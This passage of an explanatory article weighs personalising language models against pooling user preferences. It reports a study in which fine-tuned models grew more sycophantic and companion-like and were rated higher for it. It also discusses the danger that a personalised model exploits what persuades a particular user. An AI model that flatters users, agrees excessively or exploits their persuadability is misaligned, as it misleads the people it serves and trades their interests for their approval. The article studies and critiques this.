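Both kinds of fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic. Kirk and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, score the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the base and prompted models on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (presenting themselves as a companion instead of a tool), and 0.46 higher on giving specific, tailored content.

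After adjusting for length, ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 points higher for sycophancy and 1.1 points higher for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by how much each trait changed suggests that specificity contributed about twice as much to the fine-tuned models' ratings as sycophancy did. The calculation is rough, because people who like a model may also talk to it in ways that draw out more agreement. Kirk and colleagues found some evidence of this. When a user became more sycophantic, the model tended to do the same in its next turn, and users tended to follow the model in the same way.

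Many people seem to like flattery in short conversations, so modelling them separately won't remove this preference. The study measured only immediate reactions and can't show whether participants would still like these models after months of use.

### The case for personalisation

The strongest case for personalisation is that it avoids the trade-offs that pooling imposes. If a model can tell users apart, it can give group B its preferred answer without making group A's answers worse. Nobody has to choose whether to optimise for the average or for the worst-off group, or find a common zero for the groups' rewards. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that personalisation can improve service for people with minority preferences without making it worse for anyone else.

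She adds that almost everyone is in a minority about something. If people split 60/40 on five unrelated matters of style, such as formality or level of detail, a model that follows the majority on all five fully suits only 8% of them. Such disagreements are seldom serious, but they come up in every conversation, and someone in the minority on several may find the model consistently irritating.

Gârbacea considers six objections, the most obvious being that pooled models are good enough, since hundreds of millions of people use them. She replies that satisfied users have nothing better to compare these models with. PRISM-X let people make that comparison, blind and side by side, and on average they only slightly preferred the personalised model. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text tasks, but users' judgements are better evidence of benefit than benchmark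 scores. Her reply is more convincing for people with unusual preferences, whom an average can hide.

Separate models for billions of users would cost too much, but developers can instead store a small set of adjustments for each user, and one existing system serves thousands of these sets from a single graphics processor. People's preferences also change with mood and context, though Gârbacea points out that some, such as those about communication style, are fairly stable. Some critics say developers should improve models' basic abilities first, but she answers that a model that explains things at the wrong level for a user has failed that user, even if it scores well on benchmarks.

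The danger of manipulation is harder to dismiss. A model that learns what persuades a particular person can use it against them, and one that always confirms a user's opinions may leave those opinions unexamined. Gârbacea responds that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is also a form of manipulation. This is a weak answer, because a model that treats everyone alike can't exploit one person's particular fears. Her better answer is to limit what adapts:

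| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adapt freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Adapt with safeguards and user control | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety, harm to other people |

These limits also answer the objection that nobody could audit or regulate a model that behaves differently for every user. But someone has to decide where the limits lie, and people disagree about that too, for example about whether an answer on abortion is a matter of fact, a sensitive topic or a danger to others. Gârbacea suggests settling such questions through open deliberation, much as legal systems do. Personalisation therefore reduces the number of questions on which developers must combine people's preferences, but some of the most contested ones remain.

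The gain also depends on what people are willing to reveal. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that learn from explicit feedback, such as ratings or stated preferences, at 74 out of 100. They rated methods that infer preferences from chat history, demographics or psychological traits at 53. If developers rely on the methods people like best, users who seldom give feedback will get answers close to the pooled model's, and most of the benefit will go to those who rate answers often.
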